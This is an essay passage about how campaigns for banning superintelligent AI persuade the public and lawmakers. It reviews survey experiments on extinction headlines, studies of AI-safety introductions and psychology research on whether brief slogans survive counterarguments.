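In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Throughout, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

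This counters a common complaint about the campaigns, that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems. It also suggests that a message as short as a headline, which cannot lay out eight premises, can change how people feel. But concern reported minutes after reading a headline may not last, and it falls well short of support for a ban.

The Existential Risk Observatory tested longer material in 2023. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis asked people in the United States and the Netherlands what might cause human extinction, had them read an article or watch a video about AI, and then asked again. More of them mentioned AI the second time, but this doesn't show that the argument convinced them, because people who have just read or watched something about AI will have it in mind either way.

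AI researchers may want a different kind of argument than the general public does. In a small pilot study in 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical ones. This fits the response to *The Compendium*, where technical readers complained most about the missing argument. A slogan that persuades a peer might therefore put off a scientist whom the peer asks for a second opinion.

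In 2024, AI Impacts tried to separate the arguments by publishing a list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk and inviting readers to vote on them. The list includes arguments about capable agents with the wrong goals, AI as a rival species, and powerful systems that nobody understands. It also counts expert opinion as a separate argument, which is how campaigners often use it. The polls are a good way to find out what AI Impacts' readers think, but the arguments those readers favour may not persuade a newcomer. The voters chose to visit the site and take part, and most had probably heard the arguments many times.

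None of these studies gave one group the short version of an argument, another group the full version, and compared the results. They show that messages about extinction can have an effect, but not whether shortening the argument strengthened or weakened that effect.

### A reason that people can repeat

The best case for brevity is García Martínez's point that lawmakers have to be able to repeat the argument. A dense argument may convince a lawmaker, but if he has forgotten it a week later, he will avoid the subject, however sound the argument was. Foster and Clement-Jones could tell the Lords that AI is "grown" because the line was short enough to remember, and everyone who heard them learned at least one premise of the argument.

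The case against brevity is that people who know only the short version may drop it when they meet a good objection. Andrea comes close to saying this when explaining ControlAI's strategy, arguing that without "genuine understanding and conviction" countries won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, or stay vigilant when circumstances change. Signing the statement takes little effort, but a ban could deprive a country of investment and perhaps new medicines, so people willing to sign the statement may not be willing to support the bill.

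Lawmakers raise objections during the briefings too. One told ControlAI that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. García Martínez suggests asking such a person whether boards always work perfectly. That is a good reply, but she won't be there to respond when a company's lobbyist explains that developers now know how to train their models better. Such conversations must be common, because lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 documented meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies in about fifteen months, compared with roughly one for ControlAI.

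No study seems to have tested whether support for the campaigns survives an objection like that, and the closest evidence comes from research on other subjects. In 1992 the psychologists Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty gave people a message about the safety of a food additive, followed by one that argued the opposite. The first message persuaded people who enjoy thinking hard about as much as people who don't, but those who enjoy it held on to their new opinion better after the second. The usual explanation is that they had thought about the reasons, while the others had relied more on cues such as who was speaking.

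If that carries over to lawmakers, signatories won over by the list of famous names are the most likely to change their minds. It might not, because politicians have publicly committed themselves and would be embarrassed to withdraw. The experiment also doesn't directly address the dispute over brevity, because it compared two kinds of people rather than two kinds of message. In a direct test, researchers would teach some people the slogan and others the reasoning behind it, wait a few weeks, present both groups with the "train it better" objection, and see who still supported a ban.
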